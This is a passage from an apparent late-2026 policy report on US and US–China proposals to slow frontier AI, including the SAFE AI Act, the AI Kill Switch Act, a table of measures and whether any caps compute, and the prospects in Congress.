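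An incident channel can still be useful. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline in June 1963 and agreed to ban most kinds of nuclear test within two months. They took another nine years to limit their strategic missiles. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), but neither has said a compute limit will be on the agenda.

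### American proposals to slow AI

Members of Congress have gone further than the negotiators. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It includes required safety plans, incident reports and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

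A fuller draft followed in early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious input, so CAISI could presumably use this power to cap it, though the draft itself does not specify a number.

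The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. It covers a system only if training cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys 40 million hours, or about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Some of the Claude models that Anthropic trained with much less than 10²⁶ FLOP might therefore fall outside the law.

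| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Does it limit compute? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Under way | No |
| US–China understanding on military AI | No published terms | No |
| White House accord with AI companies | Voluntary | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Not directly, but regulators could limit "inputs" |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | No, it requires approval before release |
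| FRONTIER Act | House bill under revision | No, and it sets no binding federal safety standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | No, training cost only decides which systems it covers |
| US rule on overseas data centres | In force | Yes, but only for China and without its consent |

No measure in force or before Congress caps American compute, and the two governments are not known to be negotiating a joint cap. Local restrictions come closest in practice. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But companies can build elsewhere, and the measures mostly reflect worries about electricity, water and land.

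On 30 November Amodei suggested another way to slow AI, in which companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He still opposes a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. That concern connects his proposal to export controls. A 90-day wait would use up a quarter of a one-year lead, so the United States could accept such delays without China's agreement only while its lead lasted. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI outright.

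The new Congress may be more willing to pass such laws. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But Trump can veto legislation, and he has resisted rules that might hold the industry back. A formal treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, including at least 11 Republicans if every senator votes. The same lawmakers are angry about chips reaching China, and many want tighter export controls.

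The SAFE AI Act could nevertheless make an agreement easier to carry out, because the US government would need legal authority over American companies before it could promise China to limit their compute. Most of the act's provisions would take effect only 18 months after enactment, so even a bill passed in January 2027 would not give CAISI that authority until the middle of 2028. If algorithmic progress continued at threefold a year, a compute ceiling would by then have to be about a fifth of today's level to stop the same models.
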